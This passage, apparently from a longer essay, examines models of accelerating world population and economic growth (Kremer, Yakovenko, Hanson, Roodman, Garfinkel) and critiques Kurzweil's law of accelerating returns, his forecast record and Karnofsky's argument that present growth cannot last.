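Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster and showed that this fitted their data, but they had no economic model to explain it. Kremer supplied one, based on the fact that one person's use of an idea does not leave less of it for anyone else. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can eventually use all of them.

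In the simplest version of Kremer's model, output depends on the level of technology A and the population p:

Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much. Kremer then adopts Malthus's assumption about population. Whenever income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to it. Better technology therefore leads to more people but not to richer people. Finally, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of potential inventors:

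A′/A = gp

where g is research productivity per person. Combining the three assumptions gives

p′/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so φ = 2. The resulting curve is nearly identical to the one von Foerster and colleagues had fitted.

If ideas can cross borders, the model does not predict that more populous countries will be richer or more inventive. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but had access to technologies invented by at least as many people. Kremer therefore tested the theory on the world as a whole, using 37 estimates of population and its growth rate going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, close to the 0.53 that the doomsday formula implies for 1960. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts.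 The size of the effect is less certain than this agreement suggests, because it rose to 1.11 points when Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced dates.

A correlation over time could arise because technology drives population rather than the reverse, so Kremer also compared regions that had no technological contact. Those with more land, and hence larger initial populations, had faster technological change, as he expected. This is better evidence for his mechanism than a curve through world totals, but there are very few such regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

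Kremer's model can also be used to ask how much of the acceleration came from growing numbers of people, and how much from ideas that made further ideas easier. Following the economist Charles Jones, he considered a more general equation, which can be written as

A′ = gp^λA^φ

where λ measures how strongly research depends on the number of people and φ how strongly it depends on existing technology. Kremer argued that φ cannot be greater than 1. If it were, income growth would have accelerated faster and faster. In fact it rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century, but certainly did not rise by another 1.5 points during the twentieth. With plausible values for the other quantities, he found that λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4 would match both ancient population growth and modern productivity growth.

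If φ is 0.4, technology in a population of constant size grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially, so its growth rate falls. On these values, the growth rate of technology rose in the past only because the population kept growing.

### Why population left the curve

Kremer's simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology. In his fuller version, people can only have children so quickly, so as technology improves faster and faster, births eventually fail to keep up and income per person begins to rise. Kremer then assumes, in line with studies of fertility, that people at low incomes have more surviving children as they become richer, while people at higher incomes have fewer. His explanations include that when wages are higher, parents, especially women, give up more income to spend time on children, and that families spend more on education.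 Population growth therefore slows because of rising incomes rather than food shortages.

Births per woman fell from about 4 in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). That is close to what von Foerster and colleagues wanted their control mechanism to achieve. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families as possible methods, and thought control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Some governments restricted births, but no worldwide mechanism ever existed.

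The predicted year has arrived, and the formula required population to pass a trillion in September 2026. The United Nations puts it at about 8.3 billion, as Kurier reports. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, puts it at 8.2 billion, according to BAQ.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*

The latest UN projections, from 2024, show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, however, estimate that world fertility probably fell below the replacement level in 2026 and that population could peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to RZN.info's *Axios* (2026).

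The first item on Bostrom's list of posthuman conditions is a population of more than a trillion. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 1 per cent of that. Its projections cover only this century and do not rule out much larger numbers later, but the historical trend no longer points towards a trillion.

Von Foerster and colleagues were right that technology would keep up with demand for food, at least worldwide. They expected any halt to come either from an outside limit or from deliberate control. Instead, technological growth changed how many children people wanted, so the process that had accelerated population growth also helped to end it. They could not have seen this effect in two thousand years of population totals, because for nearly all of that time too few people were rich enough for it to appear.

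### One accelerating law or several

Charlemagne could have predicted the date only if a single law had governed population since antiquity. Yakovenko re-examined population growth using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that it went through four phases.

From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially and took about 2,800 years to increase by a factor of e, or 2.7. Someone who lived for 50 years at that time would have seen the number of people rise by less than 2 per cent, which fits Bostrom's explanation of why nobody noticed progress. From 3000 BC to about 1700, growth was faster than exponential. It followed the equation

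N′ = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. The first term dominates in a small population and gives exponential growth, while the second dominates in a large one and gives a hyperbola. From 1700 to 2000, population followed the same equation with different constants and grew much faster. The number of people added each year quadrupled around 1693, where the two curves cross. Yakovenko attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. Since 2000, growth has fallen below the curve.

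The curve for 1700 to 2000 reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 1960 prediction, but the curve that fits the data before 1700 reaches it in 3130. If Yakovenko is right, a sixteenth-century ruler with good data and good mathematics would have predicted a date more than a thousand years too late, rather than 110 years off. If growth had continued on the earlier curve, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people. Population growth therefore pointed to a date in the 2020s or 2030s only after an industrial change that the earlier trend gave no sign of.

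Yakovenko's own forecast shows how little can be inferred from the fitted curve about future population. Since population cannot become infinite, he modifies the formula with a method that physicists use for curves that approach each other without crossing. This replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline to 5.82 billion in 2062. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already above the peak, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. The decline is harder to defend, because deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years, and births per woman are currently near the level that keeps a population stable. Yakovenko's equation does not include people's ages, and the falling half of the curve mirrors the rising half because of the form he chose. The UN projections are a much better guide here because they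 use births and deaths by age.

The physicist Sergei Kapitza modified the hyperbola differently, so that population levels off at a constant value. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2009) explains that Kapitza limited the acceleration with a timescale of about 45 years, which he took as the lifespan of a generation. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because it puts the fastest growth in 2030, when the extrapolated hyperbola reaches infinity, whereas growth had already slowed decades earlier. Both modified curves begin as hyperbolas, but Kapitza's ends in a plateau and the other in a steep decline.

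Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that both population and world output were compatible with growth to infinity in 2052, give or take 10 years. They took the peak in the population growth rate around 1970 as a sign that the world had already begun entering a new regime. Yakovenko notes that they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as final dates for population, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three exponents are close to that of a simple hyperbola, so the data up to 2000 hardly distinguished between the three dates.

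Researchers even disagree about how many periods of hyperbolic growth there have been. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, identifies three, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from AD 1400 to 1950. He sees the period since 1950 as a transition to an unknown trajectory. Unlike Yakovenko, he finds no sudden takeoff around the Industrial Revolution.

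Kremer's table also shows a long interruption in the acceleration. Population grew from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, an average of 0.12 per cent a year. In the next thousand years it grew only to 265 million, or 0.04 per cent a year. If the growth rate had been proportional to population, it would have more than doubled from the first millennium to the second, but it fell by about two thirds. Faster growth became firmly established only after 1500. A smooth curve through the whole period hides many centuries in which an observer would have seen growth slow down.

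### From population to world output

Population is an indirect measure of technology, particularly once people use better technology to become richer rather than to have more children. World output, the total value of what everyone produces, avoids this problem. It also appears to have accelerated for thousands of years, so writers who expect an economic singularity usually rely on it.

The early figures for output, however, depend on those for population. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person from 1820 onwards. DeLong (1998) extended the series to a million years ago by combining Maddison's figures with Kremer's population estimates. According to the economist Robin Hanson (2000), DeLong assumed that the linear relationship between income per person and the population growth rate from about 1850 to 1950 also held in earlier centuries, and used it to estimate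 income from population growth. An acceleration in population therefore produces an acceleration in the output series by construction, so the output series cannot confirm the acceleration in population.

The population figures also come from few sources. Kremer took his estimates for 10,000 BC to 1900 mainly from a 1978 reference work by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson's series relies on the same book through DeLong. Maddison, too, drew heavily on it for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). The book's figures for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, since there were no censuses. Early estimates can differ widely. For AD 1, the doomsday formula gives 95 million people, whereas Kremer's table has 170 million.

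Hanson used the output series to propose a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the last. In his main model, world output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years under industry. The 6.3-year figure is the model's fitted value for when industry has fully taken over. World output has never doubled that quickly, and Bostrom's figure of roughly 20 years is closer to the observed rate.

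By Hanson's estimates, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode appeared with a similar speed-up, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson regarded this as only a weak suggestion about the next century, since it generalises from two transitions and nothing in the earlier modes explains what would cause a third. Unlike in a hyperbola, the growth rate in his account stays steady within each mode, so we should expect decades without acceleration, and they don't indicate when the mode will end.

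David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to a single accelerating law, fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to the present. Roodman added a random element to the growth process itself, so that a war or a lucky invention affects the level from which all later growth starts. A simple curve fit would treat each departure from the curve as a separate error. His model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single date, and in half of them output becomes infinite by 2047.

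Roodman took the result to mean that the process is unstable, not that output would become infinite. Output could explode or, if growth damages what it depends on, collapse. The random element makes his model more realistic than the doomsday equation, but it does not resolve the main doubt. The model uses one set of constants for all 12,000 years, so the lack of acceleration since the 1960s can only count as bad luck. If the process changed then, the median date has little meaning.

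Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), questioned whether the record supports a single law of growth. Many of the early estimates are little better than guesses, so growth may not have accelerated smoothly before the modern period. He argued that a series of separate phases explains the evidence at least as well. In this account, people took up farming, growth stayed slow and irregular for thousands of years, and then the Industrial Revolution raised it sharply for reasons specific to that period. If he is right, the long-run data give no strong reason to expect another acceleration this century.

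Kremer anticipated some of the doubts about the data, arguing that random errors should hide a link between population and growth rather than create one. This is because if an estimate for one date is too low, growth over the following period will look too high, so small populations will appear to grow fast. He also found that McEvedy and Jones seemed to think that population jumped after a major invention and then levelled off, so any bias from their theory would work against his. These are fair replies to the charge that the link is an artefact, but they don't show that one law fits better than several phases, since an increase in growth during the last few centuries would produce a strong link on either view.

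Garfinkel's criticism is more persuasive on this point, because the disagreement between Yakovenko and Nielsen shows how freely the same history can be divided. A series of phases gives no basis for dating a future change, but it does not support the end-state view either. It implies that the pace of growth has changed greatly at least twice, and that people living shortly before each change could not have foreseen it from the trend.

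### The broken feedback and the prospect of restoring it

Kremer's mechanism may also explain why world output stopped accelerating at about the same time as population. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, some of those people had new ideas, and the ideas raised output again. When richer parents began to have fewer children, extra output went into higher incomes and more machines. Machines such as tractors can replace many workers, but they don't come up with new ideas as people do. On this account, the feedback broke around 1960, and there was no longer reason to expect the economic singularity that the earlier trend had pointed to.

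The account works only with Jones's version of the equation, in which φ is less than 1 and each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. In Kremer's first equation, the growth rate of technology is simply proportional to population. Population has grown by a factor of about 2.75 since 1960, so that rate should now be nearly three times as high, but it is not. Richer countries, where much of the world's research takes place, have also devoted a growing share of their people to research. In Jones's version, the growth rate of technology depends in the long run on the growth rate of the population, not its size. With λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, it settles at twice the rate of population growth.

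This implies that if population stops growing in the 2080s and nothing else changes, technology will keep improving but its growth rate will fall towards zero. That fits the developmental view less well. Moving more people into research could delay the slowdown for some time, but the share of people who do research cannot rise above 100 per cent.

AI could restore the feedback by replacing people as the source of ideas. If a society could turn extra output directly into additional researchers by building computers, it would no longer have to wait for children to be born and educated. Kremer's general equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that the amount of machine research grows in proportion to output. With the number of human workers fixed, output is proportional to A, so A takes the place of p in the equation:

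A′ ∝ A^(λ + φ)

With λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, the exponent λ + φ is 1.6 and growth is hyperbolic again. This requires only that machines can do the same research as people and are cheap enough to build in growing numbers; they do not need to be more intelligent. The outcome depends on the sum, however. If finding new ideas becomes much harder as technology advances, so that φ is −0.3 instead of 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the growth rate falls even though machines do all the research.

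The machines would also have to replace people throughout the research process. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but the remaining tenth still took a person as long as before, research would become ten times as fast and stay at that speed unless the number of people grew. Experiments that take months, or a shortage of chips or electricity, could limit progress in the same way. Even a fully restored feedback would end once output reached its physical limits. Population history contains no case of a machine taking over research, so finding out whether AI systems can do it requires testing them.

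Sandberg's view that a hyperbola signals a change of regime before the date when it would reach infinity proved right for population. An informed observer in 1960 could tell that the existing pattern of growth would break within a lifetime, so the end-state view was wrong if it meant that the conditions of 1960 would continue. The break came early, as families became smaller and growth slowed, but nothing in the curve had indicated whether growth would slow or explode. The curve also could not show how much more humanity would grow, since a population can grow at an accelerating rate for two thousand years and still stop well short of a trillion people.

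## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

World population fell behind its curve because people chose to have smaller families. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who worked on early text and speech recognition, relies on a feedback that doesn't need a growing population. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so better tools arrive ever faster. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that this has been happening since people made the first tools, and that biological evolution sped up in the same way before that. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) develops the argument and puts the Singularity, when people merge with far more intelligent machines, at around 2045. He cites the speed of progress as his main evidence that humanity's present condition is far from final and will soon be transformed.

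### How S-curves could add up to an exponential

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve and levels off as engineers exhaust the method's potential. Then a different method takes over and starts its own S-curve. He calls this change a paradigm shift, and he thinks the overall trend stays exponential because these shifts keep occurring.

His best example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that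 the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and he expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

His simplest model is the exponential case of the equations named for Vinge, in which computing power is proportional to knowledge. If W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, then

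W′ = cW

where c is a constant. To explain why the doubling time shrank, Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which itself grows exponentially. The equation becomes W′ = cNW, so the growth rate of knowledge, cN, rises exponentially too. He calls the result double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip, since its exponent rises only with the square of time, but the equations do give a double exponential.) Unlike a hyperbola, such a curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. In a discussion with the transhumanist Max More, More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, Kurzweil said that change would only look infinite to someone unable to follow it.

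The model assumes that a given percentage gain in knowledge never becomes harder to achieve, but Kremer's estimates for technology as a whole suggested that it does.

A series of S-curves also doesn't have to add up to exponential growth. Suppose a new technology appears every ten years and eventually contributes ten times as much as the last one. The total then rises about tenfold per decade. But if each technology contributes only as much as the last, the total grows roughly linearly, and if each contributes much less, the total levels off. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore depends on how much each new technology contributes and how soon it arrives.

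The top speed of human travel stopped rising after a series of faster technologies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, recounts that for thousands of years the fastest reliable way to travel was a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Trains matched that by 1830, and were then overtaken by cars, aircraft and rockets in turn. On 26 May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon, and nobody had gone faster when the chapter appeared more than fifty years later. An observer in 1969 could have plotted the earlier advances as a series of stacked S-curves and expected another one soon.

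More suggested that a cultural reaction against change might slow progress. Kurzweil replied that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends. This is decent evidence that shocks do not stop technological progress for long. It gives little reason to think that engineers will always find a better method, and the speed record stalled without any such shock.

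### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a rate of 1 in 2000 becomes 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100.

The total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. Counting every decade at its closing rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. At the opening rates it is half of that, 10,230. If the rate rises continuously, the total is

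(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

At a constant rate, a century would bring 100 years of progress. Kurzweil evidently applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, because he also writes that a century of progress will take only 25 years. Those rates give 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years of progress in that time. With continuous growth, a century of progress would take nearly 30 years.

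The counting method changes the answer by at most a factor of two, but the doubling time matters much more. Continuous growth gives about 2,200 years of progress in the century with Price's doubling time of 15 years for science and technology, and about 900 with the 20-year doubling time that Bostrom reports for the world economy. Both numbers are large, so Kurzweil's qualitative point holds even if his estimate is considerably off, provided that growth stays exponential for the whole century.

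In the 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess objects that this soon becomes absurd. In *Appendix L*, he takes the sequence to mean that progress doubles in 14 years, doubles again in seven, and so on. If the intervals did keep halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, as in Kurzweil's formula, the successive intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, so progress would not become infinite in 2028, though Bess is right that such growth can't continue indefinitely in practice.

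A greater difficulty is that progress has no standard unit, so the claim that its rate doubles every decade rests on judgements about which advances count and how much.

### Do people expect too little change?

Kurzweil thinks most people reject his forecasts because they have an "intuitive linear" view of the future. Over a short period an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume the current rate of progress will continue.

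Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) tested something close to this in *Misperception of exponential growth*. They showed people short series of numbers and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. One series was a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index should be about 22,000. Participants grossly underestimated such series. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger for series that grew faster, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth processes improved the answers.

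The bias is still easy to find. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described an epidemic with 974 cases that was growing by 26 per cent a day. After 30 days there would be about a million cases, but measures that cut growth to 9 per cent a day would hold the total to about 13,000. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. They did better when the researchers gave doubling times instead of percentages, and the median answer was correct when the question was how much time the measures would gain.

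So Kurzweil is largely right about the psychology, though Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did more than extend a straight line. Their answers fitted a model in which people expect growth to accelerate but use far too small an exponent. However, both experiments asked people to extrapolate growth that the researchers had chosen to be exponential. The results show that people would underestimate technological change if it were exponential, but they don't show that it is. Someone who had extrapolated population in a straight line from 1960 would have come much closer to today's figure than the doomsday equation did.

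### Choosing what to count

To show that progress has accelerated, Kurzweil lists milestones from the origin of life to the computer and plots the gaps between them, which shrink from billions of years to a few years. *Machines of Loving Grace* offers a simpler explanation: people remember recent history in more detail. Most people can name many individuals from the last two centuries, a handful from the seventeenth and perhaps nobody from the twelfth. Milestones chosen from the same perspective will cluster near the present even if important events happened at a steady rate.

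Kurzweil's chart plots the gaps between events against the time before the present, with both on logarithmic scales. The points lie near a straight line, so each gap is roughly proportional to how long ago it occurred. Unlike exponential growth, this pattern implies a rate of change that becomes infinite at the present day, which strongly suggests that looking back from the present produces much of the pattern. A list of events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago has the same form. The gaps are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, so history seems to accelerate towards the day the list was made. A scholar in the year 1000 who remembered the past in the same way would have seen it accelerate towards the year 1000.

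*Machines of Loving Grace* adds that Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, and that his biological milestones mostly lead to human beings. Kurzweil replies that he found the same trend in fifteen lists from other sources. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but not the objection about perspective, because the people who made those lists also looked back from the recent past.

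Some of the acceleration must be real, since by almost any measure technology changed more between 1800 and 2000 than between 800 and 1000. The dispute is over whether the acceleration has continued. Vaclav Smil, whom Bostrom cites for the exceptional pace of the last six generations, thinks the most innovative decade was the 1880s. Inventors and engineers then opened the first public power stations and produced the steam turbine, the petrol-driven car, the modern induction motor and a cheap way to make aluminium, and Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves. Smil's *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005) dates the technical foundations of modern life to the period from 1867 to 1914.

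Kurzweil's estimate that the twentieth century brought 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000 implies that the rate doubled every decade. If the same doubling extends back to the 1880s, that decade brought less than two days of progress at the rate of 2000, and the 1990s brought about 2,000 times as much. That is very hard to believe, because the 1880s introduced electric power to cities. Smil's ranking favors older inventions, because they get credit for everything that people later built on them, and nobody can yet say what the inventions of the 2010s will lead to. But even a large correction for this bias would leave the 1880s and the 1990s much closer together than a factor of 2,000.

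Economic output, the index that Bostrom suggested, depends less on such judgements. Kurzweil predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, and he wrote in one of the essay's headings that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble. He said that American policymakers regarded growth of 3.5 per cent a year as safe. Doubling from that rate would have brought growth to 7 per cent in 2011 and 14 per cent in 2021. The United States entered a recession in March 2001, and its economy has since grown by a little over 2 per cent a year on average.

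Kurzweil also ridiculed projections of the US pension system that, by his account, assumed growth of 3.5 per cent a year for fifty years. He called them linear, although growth at a fixed percentage is exponential. So far, the projections he described have been too high, and his own were much higher.

Kurzweil argues that the statistics miss improvements in quality. He cites economists who estimated that existing goods improved by 1.5 per cent a year, when official figures allowed for only 0.5. Adding the missing percentage point to growth since 2001 gives a little over 3 per cent, which still shows no sign of doubling. Max More offered a better explanation for part of the gap. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Such a delay could make the statistics a poor guide to new technologies,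 but it also means that rapid technological progress need not quickly transform how people live.

In 2001 Kurzweil applied his law to all technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he states it for information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower law fits the evidence much better, but it needs a further argument to connect cheap information to a transformation. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, which found that even within computing, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in weather prediction, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go.

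### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

If technology as a whole follows an S-curve, the main question is how high the curve goes. A logistic curve with initial growth rate r and ceiling K has a proportional growth rate of r(1 − X/K), where X is the current level of technology. While X is a small fraction of K, this rate is close to r whatever K is, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

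The two curves in this table have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. The first starts at 10 with r = 0.1, and the second at 10.1 with r = 0.097.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| 15 | 43.3 | 43.1 |
| 20 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 40 | 355 | 467 |
| 60 | 803 | 2,541 |
| 100 | 996 | 9,428 |

For the first twenty years the curves differ by no more than 1 per cent, which is less than the error in almost any measure of technology. An observer in year 20 would have seen the quantity grow sevenfold but could not tell which curve it was on. After a century, one curve is nearly ten times as high as the other.

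Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examine this problem in general. They describe an S-curve by the equation

y′ = kH(y)y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling. Early data reveal k, and only late data reveal H. If the process is known to be exactly logistic, three perfect measurements are enough to determine the whole curve. But a real process may have a different H. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling, so that growth up to then is purely exponential. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5 and 5 are identical until the lower one is halfway up, and even an unlimited number of perfect measurements before that point could not separate them.

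When people fit S-curves to incomplete data, they tend to underestimate the ceiling. The fit usually places the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Geologists and others have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production on this basis, but output kept rising. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 put total COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the true number was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an estimated ceiling as a lower bound in many cases, and they regard knowledge of the underlying process as the main remedy.

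This weakens the best-known attempt to find where humanity is on the curve. *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change*, by the physicist Theodore Modis (2002), used thirteen lists of milestones reaching back to the origin of the universe. Kurzweil drew on the same material for his 2005 book. Modis assumed that the milestones were equally important and defined importance as the increase in complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A shorter gap therefore meant a larger jump in complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the jumps and preferred the logistic. On that curve, the rate of change had already reached its peak and would now fall.

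Modis's result shows that the same kind of milestones can support the opposite forecast to Kurzweil's. But it isn't strong evidence that the midpoint has passed, because such fits tend to put the midpoint near the present wherever it really is. The lists are also biased towards recent events, and they may thin out at the very end because compilers hesitate to call something only a few years old a milestone. Modis was aware of the fitting problem. Sandberg and colleagues mention that he later advised making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling.

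On a logistic curve, rapid progress is also a poor sign that most of the rise lies ahead, because the rate is highest at the midpoint, when half the rise is over. In the table, the first curve climbs fastest in year 46, at 25 a year. People living then would correctly say that progress had never been so rapid, yet each later year would bring less. The rate is 75 per cent of its maximum at both a quarter and three-quarters of the ceiling, so someone who knew only the current rate could not tell whether most of the rise was still to come.

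The growth rate is more informative, since on a logistic curve it falls to half its initial value by the midpoint. But the early decline is so small, from 10 to 9.3 per cent by year 20 on the first curve, that ordinary fluctuations in the data would easily hide it. A succession of technologies makes a slowdown even harder to interpret, because growth also slows temporarily whenever one S-curve flattens before the next takes off.

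Kurzweil grants that matter and energy can support only so much computation. He writes that by his models humanity will not approach the limit this century, though it will become an issue within a couple of centuries. If his estimate of the physical limit is right, computing can grow far beyond its present level, but the evidence for this comes from physics rather than from the trend of accelerating progress.

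### How the forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil attached dates to many of his predictions, so his record can now be checked. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates are much lower. The table lists some of the more important forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human chess player | 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
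| Glasses write images onto the retina, and computers disappear as separate objects | 2009 | Phones and laptops remain the usual computers |
| A supercomputer matches the brain's computing capacity, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | 2010 | Happened around 2012 |
| $1,000 buys that capacity | 2023 | Consumer hardware still falls well short |
| Medicine restores Kurzweil, born in 1948, to a biological age of 40 | 2024 | Did not happen |
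| An AI passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges cannot tell it from a person | 2029 | Open |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecasts about computers have been his most accurate. In the 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and he concludes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". The rise continued while transistors approached the size of atoms, but it was slower than the 2001 essay predicted. The formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century data gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

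Kurzweil replies that even a large error of this sort moves the date by only a few years. He has a point, since computing power that doubles every 16 months makes up a factor of 20 in about six years. But the discrepancy grows if the doubling time stops shrinking. Sixteen months is longer than the one year he gave for the 1990s, so the data now look like ordinary exponential growth rather than a double exponential. In the essay, he expected computing per dollar to rise another ten-billion-fold between 2023 and 2049, which would take about 44 years at a constant doubling time of 16 months.

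The expected shift to a new technology hasn't happened either. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon, although manufacturers now stack silicon circuits vertically. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley and a director of Intel, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the number of transistors in a package still grows exponentially, but the cost per transistor has risen in the latest generations. Kurzweil expects other technologies to continue the trend after transistors reach their limits. He may be right, but current growth comes from improving silicon technology, so it is not yet the paradigm shift he predicted.

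His forecasts about the body and brain have been much less accurate. In 2005 he expected that during the 2020s instruments inside the brain would observe all the relevant features of its activity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, the best scans of living brains from outside the skull were not appreciably sharper in 2024 than in 2000. Kurzweil has blamed safety concerns for slow progress on brain interfaces, and hopes that simulated brains will reduce the need for human trials. He also points out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent. But life expectancy in the United States, which cheaper information about the body was supposed to increase, rose by only about a year between 2005 and 2023.

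The forecast for 2029 may come closest to succeeding. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. They picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a human persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on this forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much stricter rules, with two-hour interviews.

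## Karnofsky's argument that present growth cannot last

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on progress continuing to speed up. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a world economy that merely kept growing at about its present rate. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he concluded that such growth could hardly last another 10,000 years, and that the present is therefore an unstable period.

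He assumes growth of 2 per cent a year. World output grows somewhat faster than that, but part of the growth comes from poorer countries catching up, and Karnofsky takes 2 per cent as a decent guess for the most developed economies. At that rate output doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky compares this with the number of atoms in the Milky Way. He divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, and gets about 5 × 10^69. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. Most of the atoms would also be out of reach, since nobody can travel more than 8,200 light years in that time and the galaxy is far larger.

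The idea comes from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). As quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, Hanson assumed that output doubles every 15 years, which multiplies it by 10^200 over 10,000 years. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact size of the limit. At 2 per cent a year, output rises tenfold every 116 years, so even if the galaxy could support a thousand times as much as Karnofsky supposed, growth could last only about 350 years longer.

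### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

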